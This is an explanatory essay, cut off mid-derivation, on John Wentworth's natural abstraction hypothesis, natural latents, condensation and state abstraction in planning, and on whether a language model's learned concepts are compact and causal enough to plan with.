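# Natural abstractions, and whether what a model has learned is compact enough to plan with

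## What the hypothesis claims, and what planning asks of a representation

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world permits compact high-level summaries of complicated things, that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and that many other learners, including artificial neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). However, a learner may have a concept and still be unable to use it to make decisions.

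A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Suppose someone gives such a model two years of emails between a manager and an engineer, and it predicts the engineer's replies well. The manager has to tell the engineer that his project is over, and asks the model for the message he will take best. Could the model use what it has learned about him to choose the words?

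The model could draft a few messages, predict the reply to each and keep the draft with the mildest predicted reply. That may work, but there are about 10^80 ways to string together twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the model needs a way to narrow the options before comparing them. Its own drafts will be typical messages, and the best message for this engineer may not be typical. A short description of him, such as "he minds hearing news last more than he minds bad news", would help the model choose which drafts to try. The predictions also have to be accurate for messages the manager would never have written unprompted, and two years of the manager's emails are weak evidence about those.

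### Networks, representations, latents and plans

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes them to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the right answer is the word, or piece of a word, that came next in the text. If the trained network has a concept of annoyance, that is because the concept helped to predict words, not because a programmer entered it.

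A representation is a pattern of activity inside a system (the numbers it computes between input and output) that encodes something about its input or the world. If some combination of those numbers rises whenever the writer of an email is annoyed and falls when he calms down, the system represents annoyance, at least in the limited sense that the numbers contain that information.

Annoyance is also a latent variable (or latent), an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. In the emails, the observations are clipped sentences, a missing greeting, and a reply that came a day late. Annoyance isn't observed directly, but it would explain why these occur together. There is no obvious reason that two models must assume the same latent. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who could model the same observations with completely different latents.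 To find out when the agents' latents must match, they define a natural latent as one that accounts for all the dependence between the parts of a system and can be recovered from any single part.

Planning means using a model to predict and compare the consequences of several possible actions, then choosing one. Summaries make this practical by reducing the number of options to compare. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth gives the example of a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A driver choosing streets in Los Angeles can ignore every turn around San Francisco Bay and remember only the highway for the middle stretch and the rough time of arrival. With 100 routes at each end and three highways, planning the whole trip at once means comparing 30,000 combinations. Planning each end separately for each highway means comparing 600, ignoring arrival times.

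### The three claims

Wentworth's 2021 post divides the hypothesis into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Two things are far apart, in the sense of Wentworth's *Public Static* (2020), when they affect each other only through many noisy things in between. Write X for the detailed state of a system, Y for something far from it and f(X) for the summary. The condition is then

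P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that anyone who has the summary predicts Y as well as someone who has every detail. In a box of gas, each collision multiplies whatever uncertainty there was about the molecules' velocities, and soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are of any use for prediction. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but for the rest of the gearbox its angle of rotation is enough. Billions of things might affect the speed of a sled on a hill, and controlling perhaps a dozen makes the speed repeatable. These are friendly examples. Nobody has shown that an engineer reading his email is like a gas, with a few quantities that survive while the rest washes out.

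Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in ordinary thought and language. Wentworth's favourite evidence, given in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), is how fast babies learn words. An image of a million bits allows 2^(2^1,000,000) rules for sorting apples from everything else, and finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies need one or two, so they must start with a strong leaning towards certain kinds of category, and natural abstractions would explain which kinds. The argument shows that people share such a leaning, but it cannot show that the leaning comes from the structure of the world rather than from the structure of human brains.

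Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate the reasoning with a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal to the mouse, and would matter to almost any creature with almost any aim. Since most learners need to predict similar things, and few summaries are useful for predicting them, learners should end up with similar summaries.

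Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish several ways convergence could still fail. Learners might draw on the same set of possible concepts but have few in common, with one tracking a gear's speed and another its temperature. The set might also have no clear divisions, because a learner could track a weighted sum of speed and temperature, and the weights can vary continuously. The hypothesis requires the concepts learners actually use to be roughly discrete. It also requires general learners to be able to pick up the concepts they lack, as a person who has never seen snow does within minutes of seeing it.

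In 2021, Wentworth described abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one, which would ideally involve proving theorems about which systems learn which abstractions. In the AXRP interview a year later, he instead associated the mathematics with the claim that natural abstractions mostly consist of information relevant at a distance. When the host asked what range of agents would converge, he said the mathematics did not address this yet. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner still found no theorem that implied any version of convergence. It is safest to treat all three claims as empirical, with some theorems that help to state them.

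### Origin

Wentworth developed the idea in posts on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *Abstraction* page dates *What is Abstraction?* to 6 December 2019 and *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* to 19 March 2020. *Public Static* tidied up the definitions that June. In August 2020 *Alignment By Default* turned to safety and put the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI without special effort at about 10%. The three-part statement followed on 6 April 2021, with a plan to build an algorithm that would measure the abstractions in any environment. Almost two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that no major tests had appeared. Wentworth spent 2023 and 2024 mainly on natural latents, and at the end of 2025, in *The Plan*, was looking for the next piece of theory. Philosophers have long argued over an older, related idea, natural kinds, which are categories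 that belong to the world and not to human convention. Many of them would exclude cars, which Wentworth's account would probably include. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also had their own version, called universality.

### Prediction and action

Predicting the effect of an action requires a causal model, which represents how one variable responds when an action changes another, whereas a predictive model need only capture which observations go together. A model built only from counts of how often smoke and fire occur together is enough to justify calling the fire brigade when there is smoke. It can't show that fanning the smoke out of a window leaves the fire burning, or that a smoke machine won't set a theatre alight. In the standard notation, P(fire | smoke) is high, while P(fire | do(smoke)), the chance of fire when somebody makes smoke on purpose, is the same as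 P(fire).

The mistake is easier to make with people. In an invented example, a model has learned from 1,000 email exchanges, and in 200 of them the recipient was already angry when the email arrived.

| | Writer apologises | Writer does not apologise |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient already angry | 90 angry replies out of 150 | 45 out of 50 |
| Recipient calm | 2 out of 100 | 35 out of 700 |
| All recipients | 92 out of 250 (37%) | 80 out of 750 (11%) |

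Angry replies are more common after apologies because people mostly apologise to someone they have already annoyed. Apologising lowers the rate of angry replies both among recipients who were already angry and among those who were calm, so a planner that read the bottom row as cause and effect would wrongly advise the manager never to apologise. We would expect 136 angry replies (60% of 200 plus 2% of 800) if all 1,000 writers had apologised, and 220 if none had. This assumes that earlier anger is the only thing that affects both whether people apologise and whether the reply is angry.

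If a model represents earlier anger as a latent variable and can infer it from the preceding emails, it can use the upper rows, and its predictions can then be used to make choices as well. Training for prediction favors learning such a variable because the upper rows predict better than the bottom one, but only where the anger can be inferred from the text.

*Public Static* makes the same distinction, between summaries that answer only questions about correlations and summaries that also answer questions about interventions. One action at the level of the summary covers many at the level of detail. "Apologise", for example, covers thousands of wordings, some of them insulting. Wentworth considers it too strict for many real uses to require that the summary hold under every detailed intervention. The equations for fluids fail if someone pushes all the molecules in a region into one corner,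 but they are still useful. A weaker requirement is that the summary hold for detailed states drawn from those that fit the high-level action. By that standard, the manager can plan with "apologise" if ordinary apologies have similar effects on the engineer.

### Three senses of "succinct"

A person who calls a model succinct may mean that its description is short, that it has few dimensions, or that querying it takes little computation. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a few lines of code can define a chess program that follows every legal line of play to the end and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The program would play perfectly, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. Chess programmers also have tables that store the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The tables take up terabytes, but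 looking up a result is almost instant.

A representation with few dimensions doesn't necessarily have a short description or give quick answers. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of one-way permutations, functions that scramble a number and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled number has a single dimension and contains all the information in the original, but it is of no practical help in recovering the original. They also quote Wentworth's example of a wooden chair, in which a full table of how the patches of wood in one part depend on the patches in another grows exponentially with the number of patches. For 100 patches, each with ten possible states, the table has 10^100 entries.

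Abstractability is a claim about dimensions. The theory around it concerns which information gets passed on, and *The Plan* concedes that the theory has much less to offer on how to represent that information. Planning depends mostly on the representation, because a search has to query the model many times. Ten candidate messages at each of five turns make 100,000 sequences, even before counting the engineer's possible replies. At a second per query the search takes 28 hours, and at a millisecond it takes under two minutes. Finding a good summary can also take a lot of computation (the 2021 post rules out brute force even for simulated systems), but a learner does that work during training, whereas it runs queries every time it plans. A model is therefore succinct enough to plan with if it is short and causal, and can be queried fast enough for a search over possible actions to use it.

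### Shared concepts and usable ones

Every chemist has the concept of a freezing point. A commenter on *The Plan* observed that there is no intuitive explanation of why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C. A molecular dynamics simulation, which moves the molecules step by step according to the forces between them, gives the figure, and its code is easy to follow. But a chemist who wanted to alter the molecule so that it froze two degrees lower would have to simulate or test each candidate. Another commenter replied that rules of thumb might well explain why the figure is −98 rather than −108. So learners can share a concept that none of them can plan with at one level of precision, though it may be usable for coarser decisions.

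The reverse also happens. A teacher may sort pupils into types that no colleague would recognise, and seat them accordingly with great success. On AXRP, Wentworth gives the extreme example of a system that could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, decrypt its outputs and still behave optimally. He doubts that evolution or training produces such systems, since he expects both to favour solutions that survive small changes in the data or the weights. Good behaviour alone does not rule such systems out, so any reason to think them rare has to come from how learners are made, as his does.

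In the same interview, Wentworth gives a reason to expect the two properties to go together. An agent can affect distant things only through information that persists over that distance, so the summaries that are good for predicting at a distance are also the ones worth controlling. This seems right, but it identifies only what a planner should care about, not how hard it is to work out the effect of an action. For example, the manager and the model may agree perfectly on when the engineer is annoyed, yet neither may be able to predict which of ten messages will annoy him least.

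## Mathematical results on when two learners must share a concept

The manager and the model might agree by luck on when the engineer is annoyed. Wentworth has looked for conditions under which two learners must share a concept. An early result was a theorem about what information is preserved through a long series of steps.

### Information at a distance

*The Telephone Theorem* takes its name from the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is either yes or no, and each person mishears it 5% of the time. After one whisper, the listener has 0.71 bits of information about the original, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. After twenty whispers, the listener is right 56% of the time and has about 0.01 bits. Now suppose the first person can whisper in English or French, and everyone repeats the message in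 the language they heard. The twentieth listener still knows for certain which language the first person used.

The general argument is short. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n whispers, with each message depending only on the one before it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits that Mₙ gives about M₀. It can't rise along the line, because nobody can restore what an earlier person lost, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on each step loses almost nothing. A step loses exactly nothing only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

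fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)).

Some feature of the message passes to the next person unchanged, and that feature contains all the message's information about the original. Wentworth calls this feature a deterministic constraint.

In a physical system, layers of matter take the place of the whispers, such as the many layers of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen. Random air currents destroy information about the toaster, but the drop in temperature from each layer to the next does not, because anyone who knows the pattern can correct for it.

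The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose we cut two copies of a piece of string with small independent errors in length, throw away the original, cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length drifts less each round because the errors are averaged over twice as many strings. If each cut adds an error with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which never exceeds σ². The average length of a distant generation therefore estimates the original length as well as a single direct copy would.

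Leon Lang commented under the post that the mathematics seemed nearly tautological. The function f can always be the conditional distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), so the theorem shows only that this distribution is all anyone needs to predict M₀, and that it eventually stops changing. Lang thought Wentworth wanted something more useful, such as a temperature or a length, and saw no general way to find one. The theorem also assumes a single fixed thing to predict, whereas a good summary of a nearby object should help predict many different distant things.

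### A small numerical example

Wentworth tested the wider idea in *Computing Natural Abstractions* on a simulated system of 50,000 variables laid out on a flat surface, each a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus random noise. In such a system, the covariances between two groups of variables describe all the dependence between them. Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables and applied a singular value decomposition to the table of 14,061 covariances between them. This rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, each linking one weighted sum of variables in one neighbourhood to one weighted sum in the other. Each pattern's singular value is its strength, and the number of non-zero singular values is the number of summary figures needed to capture the dependence between the neighbourhoods.

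At most seven values were clearly larger than rounding error, and probably only three were real. A third neighbourhood gave a similar count, and two of the weighted sums relevant to it were almost identical to two relevant to the second (correlations of about 0.996). So the summary was small, and much of it was the same for both neighbourhoods. It also stayed the same size as Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, even though the number of variables on the boundary grew.

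The slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* list the leading singular values from an example of this kind: 598,000, 121, 0.191, 0.00103 and 0.000201. The first is almost 5,000 times the second, but that ratio exaggerates how much of the information one number carries. Singular values of covariances depend on the units, and a small one can carry a lot of information if the underlying variables hardly vary. The number of non-zero singular values doesn't depend on the variables' scale.

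When Wentworth instead connected the variables at random, so that every variable was only a few steps from every other, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and matched less reliably. The simulation supports abstractability in one kind of linear system, but nothing in it learned, so it provides little evidence about convergence.

### What follows if a small summary exists

The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, is about estimating an unknown quantity Θ from independent samples X₁, …, Xₙ. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), the sum of the samples and the sum of their squares are enough, however many samples there are. Under some technical conditions, the theorem says that a summary of fixed size exists only for distributions of the form

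P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(U(Θ) · Σᵢ g(Xᵢ)) · Πᵢ h(Xᵢ).

Statisticians call these the exponential family. The function g turns each sample into a short list of numbers, and the sum of the lists is the summary. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Wentworth's generalised version allows the variables to differ and to interact, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. The distribution is then a product of factors ψᵢ(Xᴺⁱ | Θ), where Xᴺⁱ is a small group of variables. Suppose some summary G(X) has far fewer dimensions than X and satisfies P(Θ | X) = P(Θ | G(X)). Then

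P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᴺⁱ)) · h(X) · Π ψᵢ(Xᴺⁱ | Θ),

where the final product covers only a small set of exceptional factors and the sum covers all the rest. A learner in such a world could keep its summary up to date largely by addition.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, objected in 2023 that the theorem assumes nearly everything of interest. It assumes that G exists, when the puzzle is why the world so often permits a G at all, and a small one. Wentworth had conflated a small Θ with a small G. He agreed that the gap between them was large and that he had not paid it enough attention. He had also hoped to prove that natural abstractions always lead to exponential-family distributions, but the proof failed, and he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought the claim was 80% likely to be false.

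### Natural latents

Natural latents drop the long chain and the infinite limit. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, say the engineer's emails from March and his emails from October. A latent L is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L). Once L is known, the March emails give no further help in predicting the October ones.
- Redundancy: L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either month alone is enough to work out L.

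Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how badly each condition fails, in bits. For redundancy the error is the conditional entropy H(L | Xᵢ), the average number of bits that someone who has seen Xᵢ still needs in order to pin down L. For mediation it is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits it costs to encode data with a code designed for the wrong distribution:

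D_KL( P(X₁, X₂, L) ‖ P(L) · P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L) ) ≤ ε_med.

This equals I(X₁; X₂ | L), the information the parts still share once L is known. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses mutual information throughout, which some readers will find easier.

Mediation requires L to contain everything the two months have in common, including the engineer's job, his spelling and how he signs off, while redundancy limits L to what each month reveals on its own. If a trait affects both months but shows clearly in only one, no exact natural latent exists. In general, an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy some deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias don't have even an approximate natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias.

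### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem concerns two latents that may come from different models. Let M be any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and let R be any latent that each of X₁ and X₂ determines on its own. Then M determines R.

In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is fixed. R is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. A quantity determined by each of two independent variables can't vary, so R must be constant for any given value of M.

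The approximate case takes two steps. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors of R. The uncertainty about R, given M, splits into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would leave:

H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁).

The part left over is at most ε₁. The part X₁ removes is limited by how much X₁ reveals about X₂, plus whatever X₂ leaves unknown about R:

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | M, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε₂.

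Adding these gives H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

Three properties of natural latents follow, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives them in much the same way. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because it is redundant and every mediator therefore determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it is a mediator and therefore determines every redundant latent. Finally, two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they contain the same information.

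The first property applies to translation between agents. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use entirely different latents, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate between X₁ and X₂, so Bob might use either one as his latent. X₁ alone and X₂ alone must therefore each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

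The result guarantees a function from Bob's latent to Alice's, but not one in the other direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. Computing the function could also be infeasible, as with the one-way permutations of Chan, Lang and Jenner.

### Coins and gases

Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly. The first median is the redundant quantity. The first batch determines it completely, and the second nearly does, because the two medians usually agree unless the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the remaining uncertainty as 0.058 bits.

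Their general formula counts that error twice, so they conclude that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately, as above, gives a limit of 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits. By a normal approximation, the actual uncertainty about the median is about 0.04 bits, down from one full bit before any flips, so the theorem's limit is fairly tight here.

A gas is closer to the cases the theory is meant for. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two chunks of gas at equilibrium in a closed container, some distance apart. Each chunk holds enough molecules to determine the temperature very precisely. Chaotic collisions make the chunks almost independent once the temperature is known, so temperature is very nearly a natural latent. Bob might describe the gas by tracking every molecule between the chunks. If his description accounts for the dependence between X₁ and X₂, it must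 also determine the temperature.

A summary can be too precise to be a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a die rolled many times, where leaving out any one roll barely changes the estimate of the bias. The bias works as a natural latent, but the exact proportion of each face does not. Anyone who knows the exact proportions and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll, which breaks both conditions. The summary must therefore give the proportions only approximately.

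These results assume that Alice has a natural latent and don't explain why she would. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a learner that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with faulty inputs will tend to track what many inputs agree on. When a natural latent exists, both pressures lead to it. This argument is plausible, but the theorems don't model a learning process.

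### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The definition above is the deterministic one. An earlier definition allows a latent to contain randomness that the observations do not determine. It requires only that L give no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known, and none about X₁ once X₂ is known. The errors in these two conditions are I(L; X₂ | X₁) and I(L; X₁ | X₂).

Suppose somebody's mirror fogs at about the same room temperatures that give them goose pimples. After looking at the mirror, they learn nothing more about the temperature from their skin, though they still don't know exactly what it is. The exact temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic version is whether the temperature is in the range that produces fog and goose pimples. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because you only need to find three variables that each mediate between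 the other two, but deterministic latents give cleaner theorems. Does the existence of one kind imply the existence of the other?

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with a comparable error. That August they posted their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. They redrew the latent at random from one observable, so that one redundancy condition held exactly, then considered versions in which no error could fall without another rising. They argued that values of such a latent could be merged until the observables determined it, with the error growing by a factor of nine at most. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, which Wentworth and Lorell could not repair. The translation theorem is unaffected because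 it assumes deterministic latents.

Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with frontier language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent D such that, for every latent L,

I(X₁; X₂ | D) + H(D | X₁) + H(D | X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁; X₂ | L) + I(L; X₁ | X₂) + I(L; X₂ | X₁) ],

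with C = 1771. Another researcher had already formalised the same conjecture by hand, and the proof passed against that version too, which rules out the worry that the models had proved some subtly different statement. Other contributors then lowered the constant to 698, and later to 96, the lowest value reported in the discussion of the proof. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but a contributor showed that it is at least 1.948. There are also machine-checked versions for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

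| Constant C | Status | Limit on deterministic error if the stochastic error is 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2025 proof, withdrawn | 0.09 bits |
| 1771 | First Lean proof | 17.7 bits |
| 698 | Improved proof | 7.0 bits |
| 96 | Improved proof | 0.96 bits |
| 1.948 | No smaller constant can work | 0.019 bits |

The size of the constant matters for Carol's coin. A second batch of flips halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are. The bias therefore misses each redundancy condition by about half a bit, for a total error of one bit. Two batches of 1,000 flips share only about 3.9 bits, so we know without any theorem that a D that never varied would have a total error of 3.9 bits. That makes a guarantee of 96 bits uninformative here, though a guarantee of about two bits would be useful.

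It also matters that the theorem adds the errors together. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to a version that instead requires D to mediate at least as well as L and limits only the redundancy errors. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip, X₂ a noisy copy of it, and L a latent that reveals X₁ one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank. L mediates very slightly better than nothing and has a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, so if it mediates at all, its redundancy error is a hundred times larger. This ratio grows without limit as L is made blank more often.

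Lorell thought the argument was too ugly to write out in prose, and hopes for a shorter one that would explain why the result is true. One person who worked on the bound doubted that it was especially important to the wider programme.

### Criticisms, and what Wentworth conceded

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique in March 2023, before natural latents took their current form. They objected that the theorems dealt only with infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information reaches another galaxy, so the speed doesn't qualify as an abstraction under a theorem about infinite distance. Wentworth agreed and said finite cases had become a main focus of his work.

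Soares made a similar complaint later that month about a different result. Wentworth had defined redundant information as whatever survives when one repeatedly picks a variable at random and redraws it to fit all the others. He claimed that, given this information, variables far along an infinite sequence become independent of the rest. Soares wanted to apply this to a finite set of objects, such as windows, and found an example in which the redundant information in an infinite system was not the limit of the redundant information in finite versions of it. Wentworth replied that they had talked when he was most optimistic about how widely the mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. The error terms of natural latents largely answer this objection, since they apply directly to two finite parts of the world.

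A more serious problem, which Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out, is that the theorems do not show that the summary of distant information is low-dimensional. Wentworth had written that the theory came close to proving that it is. He conceded that he had been overexcited, and explained that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, which was arguably not true in general.

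A natural latent can be large. Let X₁ and X₂ be two copies of the same novel. Each determines the whole text, and the copies are independent once the text is known, so the natural latent over them is the entire novel. No smaller mediator exists. The theorems therefore give conditions under which two learners must have the same information, but they don't show that the amount of information is small. Abstractability needs separate evidence in each domain, as does the usefulness of a shared latent for planning.

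Soares also expects that any definition loose enough to count windows as natural abstractions will admit an enormous number of others, and that which ones a mind uses will depend on its architecture, training and goals. The uniqueness result doesn't rule this out, because it gives at most one natural latent for each pair of parts, and the world contains a vast number of pairs. Two learners who attend to different pairs could both have natural concepts but share few of them.

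### The same predictions and the same parts

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same things. According to a rule in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell's paper, if Bob's distribution differs from Alice's by a KL divergence of δ bits, Bob's latent still mediates in Alice's terms with at most δ bits of extra error. But δ covers the whole observation, so if two language models differ by 0.05 bits per word, δ is 100 bits over 2,000 words. The theorem then guarantees nothing about a concept that takes ten bits to specify, though the models might well share it anyway.

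Bob's latent must also account for all the dependence between the parts. If Bob is a small model that has learned the engineer's moods but not his habit of signing off with an initial, the initials still make the March and October parts dependent. This remaining dependence counts as mediation error in the theorem, even when Alice's concept has nothing to do with initials.

The agents must also divide the world in the same way. Chan, Lang and Jenner show that a natural latent can exist under one division and not under another. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, both left or both right. If the parts are the two positions, either one determines the side, so the side is a natural latent worth one bit. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass determines the side but the distance doesn't,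 and the two can be independent of each other. The side is then no longer a natural latent, although the particles and the predictions are the same.

Wentworth answers that physics supplies a preferred division. Influences travel locally, so a sensible description keeps different patches of space and time separate, and a learner's senses won't normally mix distant patches. How the learner describes each patch internally makes no difference to the theorems. The critics doubted that this was enough, since the centre of mass is a reasonable quantity to use and it mixes two places.

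Locality seems a good answer for gears and gases, but it is less helpful when the two learners are a person and a language model. The manager sees the engineer's face and hears his tone of voice, while the model has only the emails. They could use the emails as their common parts, but then the theorem would cover only concepts that can be inferred from each email alone (or from each month's emails, if the parts are months).

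### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed an alternative called condensation, which Abram Demski introduced to a wider audience in November 2025 with *Condensation*. Ordinary information theory studies how to encode data for a reader who will want all of it, whereas condensation is more like organising a library for readers who will each want only some of the books. *Condensation and Relevance* compares the contribution relation, one of the main ingredients of condensation, to a card catalogue, because it specifies which latents to fetch for each observation.

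In its simplest form, the theory requires a set of latents such that, for any group of observations, the latents needed to reconstruct the group take up no more bits in total than the group itself. For two observations, X₁ and X₂, such a system has one shared latent and one private latent for each observation. The shared latent is a natural latent. X₁ has exactly as many bits as the shared latent and its private latent combined, so it determines both, and the same is true of X₂, which gives redundancy. The total for all three latents can match the bits in the pair only if the latents are independent, which gives mediation.

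The two theories give different results when there are more observations. Flip three coins, a, b and c, and let X₁ show a and b, X₂ show b and c, and X₃ show a and c. Nothing is common to all three observations, so no single latent can be recovered from each of them and also explain how they are related. Condensation instead treats each coin as its own latent, marked with the two observations it contributes to. Any one observation then takes two bits to reconstruct and any two take three, which is the minimum. *Research Directions in Condensation* gives a more realistic version with biased dice, in which each observation provides evidence about some of the dice and the biases are the latents. Facts about a person probably overlap in this way too. For example, the engineer's workload may show in his calendar and his emails, and his annoyance in his emails and his face.

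Condensation predicts that two agents will use the same latents only if both have organised what they know efficiently. This is a stronger requirement than for natural latents, since a natural latent in Alice's model is a function of any mediating latent Bob might have, however inefficient Bob is. Efficient organisation is closer to what a planner needs, because it lets the planner retrieve only the information relevant to a question. However, the condensation score measures bits and ignores computing time, so a latent that takes a year to decode can score as well as one that can be decoded immediately.

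## Theory of planning with simplified models

Computing time matters more for planning than for prediction, especially when good actions are rare. A model might simulate 100 replies to predict how an engineer will react to one message. If only one draft in 1,000 would get a good reaction, finding one means testing about 1,000 drafts, which takes 100,000 simulated replies. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, point out that people usually plan to cause things that would otherwise be unlikely. Planners therefore have to search well beyond the typical cases that are enough for prediction, and to remember and compare the candidates.

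Uncertain outcomes make it even harder to plan several steps ahead. With five possible actions at each step and three possible outcomes of each action, a ten-step plan has 15^10 branches, or about 577 billion. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) describes how planners can reduce this number by merging outcomes that call for the same next action. If all three outcomes can be merged at every step, 5^10 branches remain, or just under 10 million.

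### When a simplified problem gives the right plan

The standard model of a series of choices is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count for γᵗ times its size. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward that a planner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

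Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum is over the next states s′ and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each detailed state to one of a smaller number of merged states. The rewards and transition probabilities of a merged state are weighted averages over the detailed states inside it. The planner solves the smaller problem, then takes whatever action is best for φ(s) whenever it is in s. The resulting plan is optimal in the full problem if φ merges two states s₁ and s₂ only when one of these conditions holds:

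- Same rewards and transitions: for every action, s₁ and s₂ give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each merged state.
- Same optimal action values: Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) uses a grid to illustrate how abstraction can reduce the number of states in a planning problem. The only reward is at the top of the grid, so moving sideways makes no difference and a planner can merge each row into a single state. A grid with ten rows and four columns shrinks from 40 states to ten, and it would still shrink to ten if it had a million columns.

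The first condition implies the second, but not the reverse. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now has the same value as one that gives a reward of 1 a step later. Merging the two would leave every decision correct, but the merged model could no longer predict when the reward would arrive, so a good model for planning can be a poor one for prediction. Whether a model is good for planning also depends on the planner's aims, since different rewards give different action values. A parcel courier and a drain inspector could each have a perfect simplified model of the same town, with few categories in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five criteria for merging states, the loosest of which requires only that the same action be best in each.

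Real situations are rarely identical, so Abel and colleagues also consider merging states whose optimal action values differ by up to ε. The most that the planner can lose, compared with planning in full detail, is then

V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

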